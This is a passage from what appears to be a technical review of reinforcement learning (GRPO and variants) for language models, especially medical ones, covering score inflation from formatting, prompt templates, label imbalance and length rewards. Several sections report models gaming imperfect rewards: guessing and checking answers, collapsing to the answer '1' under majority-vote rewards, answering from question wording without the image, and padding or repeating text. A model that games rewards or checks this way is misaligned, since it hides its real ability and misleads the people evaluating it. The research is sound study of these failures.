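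On a harder set of tests, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.8 per cent with SignBalance, compared with 42.8 with GRPO. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, a task in which a model can make redundant or invalid searches and still earn full reward for the right answer. SignBalance averaged 37.8 per cent over six tests, compared with 36.0 for Search-R1, whose set-up the team followed.

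In two printed examples, the GRPO-trained model works out the right answer and then chooses the wrong letter. In one, it correctly finds that the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself is 18,107, option C, but answers B. Wang, Basu and colleagues attribute this to a habit of guessing letters. The errors could equally be slips by a very small model that had seen few multiple-choice questions in training. The researchers acknowledge they haven't measured whether SignBalance improves reasoning ability.

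### Prompt templates and lost ability

Changes in format can also make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. A prompt template is the fixed text around a question. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, each inside its own tags. Liu and colleagues, whose analysis of GRPO's loss appears above, tested how much such text matters before any reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

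| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, no template | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The weights were the same in each column, so the differences come entirely from the prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that these models' initial training included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt.

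They then trained the smaller model with Dr. GRPO using each prompt. With a suitable set of questions, accuracy reached about 40 per cent in every case. That is about 32 points above the starting model with the R1 template, but only about 7 points above it with the bare question, so most of the 32-point gain came from recovering ability that the template had suppressed. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.4 per cent, and its gain also depends on the baseline prompt. It gained 25 points over the starting model with the Qwen-Math template, but 13 over the same model with no template.

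Results from different sets of training questions support this reading. With the Qwen-Math template, training on grade-school problems gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test questions. Easy problems could hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so training probably strengthened habits it already had. With the poorly matched R1 template, a narrow set of questions led to lower final accuracy, so the model had more to learn.

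### The same answer in a different place

The scoring program can create a similar illusion. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Many such models use a typesetting command to put the final answer in a box, and many scoring programs look there first. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one model's accuracy rose by 30.6 points after training when the scoring program read only boxes. The gain was 9.8 points when the program also accepted answers stated in ordinary text in the same outputs. Before this training, the model had often given the right answer in a sentence, which the box-only program missed.

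Lyu tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the training domain. The average gain fell from 22.5 to 4.0 points when the more flexible program read the answers, so the change of format accounted for 82 per cent of the measured gain. That share was 77 per cent when language models read the answers instead, so the result doesn't depend on one hand-written program. It was still 79 per cent when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

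The format effect was close to zero on free-answer mathematics, where models nearly always boxed their answers both before and after training. It was also almost absent in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe. Lyu chose the prompts and used some scoring programs on benchmarks their developers don't use them for, so the 82 per cent isn't an estimate of how far published results are inflated.

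In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics during GRPO training, both strictly, requiring the right answer in the right wrapper, and leniently, ignoring the wrapper. A short period of training raised strict accuracy from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent and use of the wrapper from 9.2 to 53.3 per cent, while lenient accuracy changed much less.

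They also identified patterns of activity inside the model that training had strengthened, mostly ones linked to arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding these patterns to the untrained model raised its strict accuracy to 19.2 per cent without any reinforcement learning. Training first improved the model's formatting and later its mathematics. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, and strict accuracy had caught up with it.

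### Right answers by the wrong method

A model may give a correct, well-formatted answer with a long chain of relevant reasoning and still not use the method the question was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models replace the essential step of a problem with searching, guessing or checking a remembered answer. It examined 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

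In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its metal content of 81 per cent. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that it matched the percentage, and never calculated the percentages for the other candidates. In a mathematics problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to find their approximate size, then tested nearby numbers until a product matched.

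The chemistry solution does not prove its answer, because another salt might also have fitted, but the mathematics solution does, since a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues count both as shortcuts, although the mathematics solution would be a good way to solve the problem outside an exam.

By their count, shortcuts produced between 8.2 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1 per cent (GPT-4.1) of each model's correct answers. The share of all solutions, right or wrong, that used shortcuts rose from 2.2 per cent on easy problems to 28.3 per cent on competition problems and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam.

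A panel of language models made these judgements. On 300 solutions that PhD-level experts had also labelled, the panel agreed with the experts 75 per cent of the time. It missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But where shortcuts are rare, false alarms could outnumber misses, so the rates may not be lower bounds there.

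They also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. With the strictest instruction, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, and the models gave up on 22.5 per cent of them. The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore depended on shortcuts that the models couldn't replace with a derivation.

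Ren and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage models to guess and check answers instead of deriving them. If only the final answer is rewarded, guessing and checking always has a better chance of reward than giving up, and a correct guess earns as much as a derivation. They present this as a conjecture "without claiming causality", and their study includes no training experiment. Their comparison of successive model versions is also inconclusive, because shortcuts became less common in newer GPT and Gemini models but rose from 20.4 to 35.2 per cent between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

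*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) provides the closest training evidence, using logic puzzles that require a model to find a general rule. In a controlled experiment, training with an imperfect check of the model's output led to shortcuts. A stricter check, which tests whether the output still works on a logically equivalent version of the puzzle, removed the incentive to take them. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the puzzles are very different from the science problems that Ren and colleagues studied, for which such a check is much harder to build.

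## Uneven labels and other regularities in the training data

Guessing can also earn a high reward when the training labels are uneven. If 90 per cent of the cases in a medical screening set are negative, a model that always answers "negative" gets an average reward of 0.9 without reading the cases.

GRPO does not push such a model to change. If all eight responses to a case say "negative", they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. The missed positive cases lower the average reward, but they don't affect the update. Only a drift penalty could pull the model back, and developers often set it at or near zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable after the model has stopped learning from the updates.

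Early training leads towards this state. Suppose the model can't yet tell the cases apart and says "negative" with probability q whatever the case. Its average reward is

$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

which always rises with q. At q = 0.5, a typical group has four responses of each kind. On a negative case, those saying "negative" get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. On a positive case the signs are reversed, but there are nine negative cases for every positive one.

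As q rises, fewer groups contain both answers. All eight responses are "negative" in 66 per cent of groups at q = 0.95 and in 92 per cent at q = 0.99. Most of the other groups contain a single "positive", which has an advantage of −2.65 if the case is negative and +2.65 if it is positive. Clipping does little to shrink the resulting updates because, as Wang, Basu and colleagues point out, it limits the probability ratio and not the advantage. Negative cases still outnumber positive ones nine to one, so most of these updates penalise "positive" answers, which become rarer.

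A model can avoid this if it learns to tell the cases apart early enough, but the evidence in each case must be strong. When the reward is accuracy, answering "positive" earns more reward on average only if the case is more likely to be positive than negative. With nine negative cases for every positive one, the evidence must favour "positive" by more than 9 to 1. If it never does, always answering "negative" is the most accurate policy. The fault then lies in the reward, which penalises a missed positive and a false alarm equally.

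### A collapse on hospital data

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw something close to this collapse in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. They trained Qwen3-4B to classify long documents and explain its decisions. One task was to predict whether a patient would be readmitted, using discharge summaries from MIMIC, a collection of anonymised hospital records. In that task, 22 per cent of patients were readmitted. The other tasks were to decide whether a contract supports a given statement and to predict from reviews whether a conference accepted a paper.

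The model first learned to imitate explanations written by a larger model. Before starting reinforcement learning, the team sampled eight responses to each training document:

| Task | Smallest class | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 11% | 5.3% | 18.8% | 75.8% |
| Conference reviews | 37% | 8.6% | 21.9% | 69.5% |
| MIMIC readmission | 22% | 14.6% | 28.5% | 57.0% |

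The model would therefore have learned nothing from between 71 and 81 per cent of groups. Uneven labels can't be the main reason, since the reviews had fairly balanced labels and still produced mostly uniform groups. With only two or three possible answers, a confident model will often repeat itself. This model had also just learned from correct explanations of most of these documents. The imitation training left out the MIMIC documents that the larger model had failed to classify, and on those documents, 65 per cent of groups contained only wrong answers.

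The team then compared several versions of GRPO. "Filtering" means discarding uniform groups, as DAPO does, and "balancing" means training on equal numbers of documents from each class. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores. On MIMIC, always predicting "not readmitted" would give 78 per cent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

| Training | Contracts | Reviews | MIMIC |
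|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| GRPO with filtering only | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| GRPO with balancing only | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |
| GRPO with both | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |

Without balancing, the MIMIC model predicted readmission for only 6 per cent of patients and did worse than before reinforcement learning. Yet it scored higher than with balancing, 0.080 against 0.057, on an automatic measure of how well its explanations matched the patient's records. Anyone monitoring training with that score would therefore have preferred the model that rarely predicted readmission. The team attributes the higher score to the many negative predictions, which are easier to support.

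Leaving out the balancing did no harm in the contract runs, even though their smallest class was only half the size of the one in MIMIC. A likely explanation is that a contract usually contains the answer, while a discharge summary gives much weaker evidence of whether a patient will come back. At a readmission rate of 22 per cent, the evidence must favour readmission by about 3.5 to 1 for that to be the better prediction. Balanced sampling lowers that ratio to 1 to 1. The contract runs also used a small bonus for randomness in the model's choices, which may have helped to prevent a collapse, and each result comes from a single run.

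Balancing also has a drawback, because a model trained as if half of all patients were readmitted should raise more false alarms among ordinary patients. That may be acceptable if missing a readmission is worse than checking on someone who would have been fine.

### Balancing the groups that survive filtering

The order of the two steps matters because only mixed groups affect the update. For a two-class task with 16 documents per update, Zhou, Chen and colleagues draw 48 candidates from each class and sample eight responses to each. They discard the uniform groups and keep the first eight remaining documents from each class. If a class has fewer than eight left, they add random documents from that class.

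A random draw of 96 MIMIC documents would instead have contained about 75 labelled "not readmitted" and 21 labelled "readmitted". If 28.5 per cent of groups in each class were mixed, filtering would leave 21 and 6 documents, and a batch of 16 would contain only three or four readmissions. Filtering removes uninformative groups but does not correct the imbalance between the classes.

Balancing without filtering can also leave the update uneven. A batch may contain eight documents from each class, but if four groups in one class are mixed and only one in the other, four of the five groups that affect the update come from the same class. Zhou, Chen and colleagues report that without filtering, their model swung between over-predicting one class and another. The version with both balancing and filtering reached its best performance three to five times faster, even though it sampled many responses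 it later discarded.

They didn't test a version that balances the candidates, filters them and then ignores class when filling the batch. The run that collapsed had no balancing, so the case for their order rests more on the arithmetic above than on the experiment.

### Uneven mixtures of subjects

A training set can also contain far more questions on one subject than on others. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on 4,000 questions from four domains: mathematics, general knowledge, school science and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In the balanced version, a quarter of the questions came from each domain. In the skewed versions, 75 per cent came from one domain and about 8 per cent from each of the others.

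Skewing the mixture lowered average accuracy over five test sets slightly, from 46.7 per cent with the balanced mixture to between 45.8 and 46.4 per cent. Each skewed model did best on its own domain. For instance, training mostly on general knowledge raised accuracy in that domain from 14.9 to 16.6 per cent.

Their remedy, DISCO (Domain-Informed Self-Consistency Policy Optimization), multiplies the reward r by two weights:

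$$r^{\text{scaled}} = r\cdot\log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{p}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{s}$$

Here p is the domain's share of the training questions and s is the share of correct responses in the group. The advantage is the scaled reward minus the group's average. DISCO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would cancel both weights.

In the skewed mixtures, the common domain has nine times as many questions as each rare one. The domain weight is 0.85 for the common domain and 2.56 for a rare one, so a question from a rare domain counts three times as much as one from the common domain. This reduces the common domain's advantage over each rare domain to about three to one.

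DISCO's other weight favours hard questions. Without the domain weight, a wrong response always gets −1 and a correct one gets (1 − s)/s, where s is the fraction of responses that are correct. If one response in four is correct, it gets +3, and if three are correct, each gets +0.33. SignBalance does the reverse, because the few correct answers to a hard question may be guesses, and DISCO would reinforce a single lucky guess more strongly.

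Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested six small models on the skewed mixtures. Compared with ordinary GRPO, DISCO raised average accuracy from 36.5 to 40.9 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B and by about 1.6 points on two other models. Accuracy on the remaining three changed by less than half a point, falling very slightly on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

On Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy rose most in the rare domains. When three quarters of the training questions were general knowledge, accuracy rose from 57.9 to 82.6 per cent on film reviews and from 22.3 to 35.7 per cent on competition mathematics. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, since the reward and the tests both required an exact match with the reference answer. Accuracy in the common domain sometimes fell. When most of the training questions were mathematics, accuracy on grade-school problems was 55.2 per cent with DISCO, compared with 58.9 per cent with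 GRPO.

It isn't clear that correcting the mixture produced the gains. On a small Llama model, difficulty weighting alone raised the average from 26.3 to 27.9 per cent, as much as the full method did. Domain weighting alone raised it to 27.0. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, neither weight helped alone, but together they added 1.6 points. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues don't report this comparison for Qwen3-0.6B, where the gain was largest.

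The results also vary considerably for reasons other than the weighting. The team tried two stronger domain weights, 1/p and the square of the logarithm. On these mixtures, both make a rare question count about nine times as much as a common one, so they differ mainly in overall scale. Yet the Llama model trained mostly on film reviews averaged 30.1 per cent with one and 25.5 per cent with the other, a larger gap than any of DISCO's average gains.

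### A model that voted for "1"

A model can also create a regularity that was not in the data. Some developers train without reference answers by treating the most common answer in a group as correct. This assumes that the model's correct answers agree while its errors vary, which is often true at first.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight responses to each. Accuracy improved early on, then fell sharply as the model answered "1" to more and more questions. By the last 50 steps, almost every answer was "1", the training reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996, and accuracy had dropped from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. The model was then right only on the roughly 2.4 per cent of questions whose true answer was 1.

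A model that always answers "1" gets full reward under majority voting, because the reward measures agreement, but it would get almost none if graded against the true answers. Early updates favour whichever answer wins the vote. Because the same weights produce the answers to every question, updates that favour "1" on some questions also make it more likely to win on others.

Once every response is "1", the advantages are zero, as in the model that always outputs "negative". This collapse is harder to escape, because a correct answer that loses the vote to "1" is always discouraged, whereas a stray "positive" from the other model is rewarded when the case is positive.

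The drift penalty offers little protection because the model can change its answer by changing only a few tokens. Ye and colleagues found that the answer tokens moved away from the reference model much faster than the reasoning tokens did. In one example, the model correctly works out that a sum is −5/3 and then gives the answer as 1.

They therefore leave the answer tokens out of the update. The vote still determines the reward, but training can raise the reward only by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer. They also replace the all-or-nothing vote with each answer's share of the votes. To add votes, they show the model pairs of its own solutions and ask for a final answer.

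Removing the mask on the answer tokens brought the collapse back. Training stayed stable when those tokens had a quarter of their normal weight, but half the weight led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse. With the full method, accuracy averaged 35.2 per cent over nine benchmarks, close to the 35.6 per cent from training on the true answers. Majority voting reached only 32.6 per cent at its best checkpoint.

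A stronger starting model delayed the problem but did not remove it. When Qwen3-14B-Base was trained with majority voting, its accuracy on the validation questions rose from 76.3 to 79.8 per cent, then fell to 75.1. With the masked version, it finished at 80.3 per cent.

### Do medical image models use the image?

A model can learn shortcuts from the wording of questions even when the labels are balanced. Suppose half the questions in a set ask "Is there evidence of disease?" and 90 per cent of their answers are "yes", while the other half ask "Is the scan abnormal?" and 90 per cent of their answers are "no". The labels are balanced overall, but a model that reads only the question can score 90 per cent. The direct test for this shortcut is to remove the scans and measure the model's accuracy on the questions alone.

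Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran such tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two publicly released versions of it. One had been through GRPO on about 23,000 medical questions without images, the other on image questions from a collection called PMC-VQA. The test used 100 questions from each of four medical collections, with the real image, a plain grey one or an altered one. A follow-up by the same group, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, added a condition with no image at all. Average accuracy was:

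| Model | Real image | Grey image | Altered image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| After GRPO on text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| After GRPO on images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

The last column may overstate how much less the image-trained model relies on the image. Removing the image lowered the original model's score by 22 points and the image-trained model's by only 4, but substituting a grey image lowered them by almost the same amount, 13 and 12.5 points. The original model also did worse with no image than with a grey one, which suggests that a missing image may have stopped it from answering properly. GRPO may have partly taught the model to choose an answer anyway. The version trained only on text, which had practised answering without an image, improved by 12.5 points in the no-image condition.

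The results on PMC-VQA are stronger evidence of a learned shortcut, because the image-trained model had been trained on questions from the same collection. Its accuracy rose from 50 to 57 per cent with real images, but from 29 to 48 per cent with grey ones. It had evidently become much better at choosing plausible answers from the text alone. It may have learned quirks of the collection or medical knowledge that rules out some options, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

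Zafar and colleagues also measured how often an answer changed when the image did. The share fell from 48.2 per cent before GRPO to 39.8 per cent after GRPO on images. An unchanged answer may be correct for both images, such as "yes" when the question is whether the liver looks normal, so the result doesn't support their conclusion that the model ignored the image entirely in the other 60 per cent of cases. The fall is more informative than the level, but some of it could come from the model becoming more consistent.

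The evidence is thin. The two papers report matching figures for the conditions they share, so they count as one test of one family of models. One paper describes the altered image as another image from the same collection, while the other describes it as the original cut into rearranged squares. With only 100 questions per collection, the uncertainty is large. On pathology images, for example, the text-trained model scored 9 points higher with altered images than with real ones, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 21 points higher to 5 points lower. Neither paper tests the models with rearranged answer options, so the results don't show whether the models rely on option order.

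In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) offer a reason GRPO might strengthen such habits. They found that reinforcement learning on medical images mainly makes a model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach if given several attempts. If some of those answers are based on the wording, a reward for correctness will reinforce them along with those based on the image.

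In a follow-up, Zafar and colleagues tried to reward the model directly for using the image. During GRPO training, the model also answered each question with a similar image in place of the real one, and received an extra reward of 0.5 if its answer changed. Accuracy with real images was 6.7 points higher than for the original model, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.75 to 12.5 points. However, the training data overlapped with the test collections. The new model also kept its answer more often than the original when the test images were altered, 70 per cent of the time compared with 52 per cent.

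A model can also easily earn that bonus for the wrong reason, since neither answer has to be correct. The substitute image comes from a question with a different answer, but the original question may still have the same answer for both images. *Clinical Cognition Alignment for Gastrointestinal Diagnosis with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a more controlled substitute, in which experts refine an outline of the lesion in each image and the researchers erase the lesion while leaving the background unchanged. The edited image should count as normal, so a model that still reports disease must be relying on something other than the lesion.

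## Length rewards tested on medical questions

Doctors can check a medical model's answer more easily if the model explains how it got there, which gives developers a particular reason to want long reasoning chains. Rewarding length is an easy way to encourage such explanations. In *Toward Effective Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Medical VQA in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model with and without a length reward to measure the effect on accuracy.

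They used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a model with 2 billion parameters that handles both images and text. They trained it on 10,000 questions from PMC-VQA, a collection of medical image questions that Zafar and colleagues also used, and tested it on another 7,000. Training took 1,500 steps, with 8 responses to each question and a limit of 700 tokens per response. The basic reward was for using the required format and answering correctly.

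In some runs, Zhu and colleagues added a point for medically sound reasoning, using the biomedical language models BioGPT and BioMistral as judges. The judge took the reasoning chain as input and returned yes or no. On top of this, they tried two length rewards, one for all responses and one for correct responses only. They don't publish a formula or size for either. A separate run used Dr. GRPO with only the basic reward.

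| Training | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens | Reasoning score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.29% | – | – |
| GRPO | 58.04% | 66 | 7.66 |
| GRPO with the sound-reasoning reward | 59.86% | 64 | 8.07 |
| The same, plus a length reward for all responses | 50.17% | 338 | 9.42 |
| The same, plus a length reward for correct responses only | 54.68% | 224 | 7.82 |
| Dr. GRPO | 61.09% | 76 | 4.17 |

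### How much accuracy the length reward cost

Zhu and colleagues report that the length reward lowered accuracy by 7.87 points. They compared accuracy with plain GRPO, but length and reasoning score with the run that used the sound-reasoning reward. The second run is the right baseline for all three measures, because it differs from the length-reward runs only in lacking that reward. Against this baseline, the length reward lowered accuracy by 9.69 points. Giving the length reward only to correct responses lowered it by 5.18 points, not the 3.36 reported in the paper.

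Training with the length reward for all responses raised the model's accuracy by less than three points. The model scored slightly lower than a version trained by imitation on the same number of examples, which reached 52.00 per cent.

These losses are too large to come from the choice of test questions, which could explain a difference of about 1.6 points between two runs with 7,000 questions. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Zhu and colleagues report no repeat runs and Lee and colleagues found large variation in their own experiments.

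In the STILL experiments, length rewards hurt accuracy partly because responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. That is unlikely here, since the wordiest model averaged 338 reasoning tokens with a standard deviation of 96, and few of its responses would have come near 700 tokens. The printed examples suggest a simpler explanation, because their long chains repeat themselves, bring in irrelevant details and end in a wrong answer.

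Accuracy fell even when only correct responses could earn the length reward. An invented formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct response earns 1 point plus its length in tokens divided by 700, and a wrong one earns nothing. A model that is right 59.86 per cent of the time with 64 tokens earns about 0.65 on average, while one that is right 54.68 per cent of the time with 224 tokens earns about 0.72. The second model's longer chains more than make up for its lost answers. GRPO adds to the pressure for longer responses when all eight responses are correct, because length then has a large influence on their advantages.

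Restricting the length reward to correct responses may have helped mainly by keeping chains shorter. Accuracy fell at a similar rate with both rewards, by 3.5 points for every 100 extra tokens with the unrestricted reward and by 3.2 points with the restricted one. But this compares only two runs, and the rewards may also have differed in size.

### Reasoning scores that rose as accuracy fell

Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model, scored how useful the reasoning was, given the question, the correct answer and the reasoning chain. The least accurate of the five trained models in the table got the highest reasoning score, and the most accurate got the lowest. Zhu and colleagues also applied GRPO without a length reward to the base version of the same model, which had no instruction tuning. It produced 141 reasoning tokens on average and scored 9.27 for reasoning, but its accuracy was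 only 51.56 per cent.

This pattern fits the preference for length seen in other judge models. Mistral-7B also had no access to the image, so it could not check whether a fluent description matched the scan. The judges used during training received even less information. Their prompt contained only the reasoning chain, so a correct textbook paragraph about the lungs could pass regardless of what the image showed.

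Two other measures have similar weaknesses. The similarity between the reasoning and the correct answer rose from 0.46 to 0.65 with the unrestricted length reward, even though the model chose the correct answer less often. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, fell from 36.54 to 20.54. Zhu and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but repetition also makes text easier to predict.

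### Dr. GRPO and the meaning of "bias"

Zhu and colleagues ask whether normalisation bias exists in medical models. Their experiment does not examine whether a model treats groups of patients differently or learns regularities in the questions. Such regularities matter for PMC-VQA, because Zafar and colleagues found that training a model on this collection made it much better at answering the collection's questions with the image greyed out. Zhu and colleagues did not test their models without images.

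Dr. GRPO was 3.05 points more accurate than GRPO, a useful gain if it holds up in repeat runs. Zhu and colleagues also credit it with better token efficiency, but its chains were about 10 tokens longer on average. Liu and colleagues had found that Dr. GRPO mainly shortened wrong responses. Zhu and colleagues don't report the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately, so it's unclear whether it did so here.

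The reasoning score may have fallen from 7.66 to 4.17 because many of the chains had almost no content. Their lengths averaged 76 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, so many were short and a few were very long. The reward would not have discouraged near-empty chains, because a short chain with the right answer earns full marks. A hospital that wants explanations might therefore prefer the slightly less accurate GRPO model, although the reasoning scores are a poor basis for that decision because the judge favours long text.

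The experiment covers one small model and one collection of questions, and Zhu and colleagues call for tests on larger models and more varied data. It also doesn't test a length reward under Dr. GRPO, which would be informative because a small length term is less likely to dominate the update there.

### Penalties and padding in a 32-billion-parameter model

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, tried two kinds of length control on Qwen3-32B, a much larger, text-only model. They first trained the model to imitate about 140,000 worked medical examples, then applied GRPO, with groups of four responses, to a random tenth of a large set of biomedical multiple-choice questions. They averaged the loss over all tokens, as DAPO does, and dropped the drift penalty.

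The first test used DAPO's gradual penalty for responses near the length limit. The average response length fell from 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465. Starting the penalty at a quarter or at half of the limit gave almost the same final length. If the limit was 4,096 tokens, as in the final training settings, the penalty began at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and did not directly favour responses as short as 245. Learning to avoid very long responses may have shortened the others too, or the correct responses may already have been shorter.

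Adly and colleagues found some of the short responses poorly written, with what looked like hallucinations. Response length became unstable after step 500 and dropped sharply after step 600. Adly and colleagues concluded that the penalty was too blunt and was suppressing reasoning the model needed.

Adly and colleagues switched to the cosine reward of Yeo and colleagues, which favours short correct responses and long wrong ones. Responses then grew gradually, which Adly and colleagues took as a sign of more thorough reasoning. But the model also began to raise its reward by repeating phrases, as Yeo and colleagues' models had done on mathematics. Adly and colleagues therefore penalised responses in which too many three-word sequences recurred. This catches much shorter repetitions than Yeo and colleagues' penalty, which used 40-token sequences, but it also counts ordinary terms such as "chronic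 kidney disease" each time they recur.

Around step 526, the model started putting nearly every word in bold and adding meaningless phrases, and its reasoning became inconsistent. It recovered as training continued. Adly and colleagues credit the combination of rewards for the recovery, but they had no comparison run without those rewards. It is also unclear whether the length reward caused these problems. *OpenMedReason* (2026), which describes a 7-billion-parameter medical image model trained without a length reward, reports that earlier runs had also collapsed, with long responses.

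The whole reinforcement-learning stage changed accuracy only slightly:

| Benchmark | After imitation training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 79.3% | 81.6% |
| PubMedQA | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| MedQA | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| MedMCQA | 72.3% | 71.9% |

The average gain is about one point. It can't be credited to the cosine reward, because the same stage also rewarded correct answers and the required format.

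The 0.4-point drop on MedMCQA could easily be chance. Adly and colleagues argue that it happened because GRPO favours the detailed answers people prefer, while MedMCQA mostly tests quick recall of facts. But their reward contained no human preferences, and for correct answers it favoured short responses.

They also saw the model reach the right answer choice through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, though they don't say how often. All their GRPO questions were multiple choice, and the cosine reward gives a higher score to a short correct guess than to a long correct derivation.

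### Letting the user set the length

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-U1*, rewarded a model for matching a length that the user requests. For a response with L reasoning tokens, the length reward is

$$R^{\text{length}}=\max\left(-1,\ \min\left(1,\ 1-\frac{|L-L_{\text{target}}|}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

The constant α sets how quickly the length reward falls as the response's length moves away from the target. An exact match earns 1, a miss of α tokens earns 0, and a miss of 2α or more earns −1. Zhang and colleagues relate α to the maximum output length but don't give its value. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and the format adds or subtracts another point.

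If their format scores are equal, a wrong response can at best tie with a correct one, and only when the wrong one matches the target length exactly and the correct one misses it by 2α or more. The model can still raise its average reward by trading some accuracy for a closer match. Text beyond the target lowers the reward until the minimum is reached, so the model can't keep gaining by padding. When every response in a group is wrong, the length term may determine the update, but it still trains the model to match the requested length rather than write as much as possible.

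They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 8 responses per question and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The results for the larger model were:

| Test | Untrained | Trained by imitation | Med-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDiQ (patient cases) | 60.94% | 64.84% | 65.63% |
| EHRNoteQA (discharge summaries) | 39.08% | 42.53% | 52.87% |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 8.16% | 12.65% | 17.74% |
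| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 22.66% | 43.34% | 57.55% |

The impressive gain in medical calculations probably came more from the correctness reward than from the length reward. Zhang and colleagues don't report a matching run without the length reward. The smaller model's accuracy on MEDiQ fell from 53.12 to 50.78 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues' more useful evidence comes from giving the trained 3-billion-parameter model different reasoning lengths at test time. On most tasks, accuracy peaked at around 512 tokens and then declined. On MEDiQ, longer reasoning lowered accuracy. They suspect that such questions depend on quick recognition, and that extra reasoning gives the model more chances to contradict itself or invent facts. They used the same weights at every length, avoiding a problem in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, where each length reward produced a different model.

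The exact peak is uncertain. The published scores are consistent with test sets of only 128 questions for MEDiQ and 87 for EHRNoteQA, so one answer on EHRNoteQA changes accuracy by more than a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also tested a limited range of lengths and acknowledge that accuracy might recover beyond it. A peak at 512 tokens is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' best results at fewer than 80, since a discharge summary may need far more reasoning than a question about one image.

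*ControlMed* (2025) also describes a model with adjustable reasoning length. Its accuracy on MedQA rose from 64.5 per cent without reasoning to 78.0 per cent in the mode that allows the most reasoning. On MedMCQA, it rose only from 59.2 to 62.2 per cent. Written reasoning can therefore be very helpful on medical questions, but comparing it with no reasoning doesn't show how long it should be.

Zhang and colleagues met another length problem when scoring open-ended answers. They first tried BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference. When the reference was a full sentence about the ratio of a baby's weight to that of the placenta, an answer that stated only the ratio scored just 0.01. A BLEU reward therefore favours restating the sentence over answering briefly. An exact-match score had the opposite fault, because the model adapted too closely to a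 small set of short answers. Averaging the exact-match score with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in order, gave better results than exact match alone.

### Narrower length rewards in later medical models

Later medical projects have used larger models than Zhu and colleagues did. The ones described here limit which responses can earn a length reward, or how large that reward can be, but they don't repeat Zhu and colleagues' comparison.

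Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaThink-Med*, reward long responses only when the question is hard and the answer is wrong. They estimate difficulty from how often the model is right and how uncertain it is. Uncertainty here is the average entropy of the least predictable 20 per cent of a response's tokens, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The length term is

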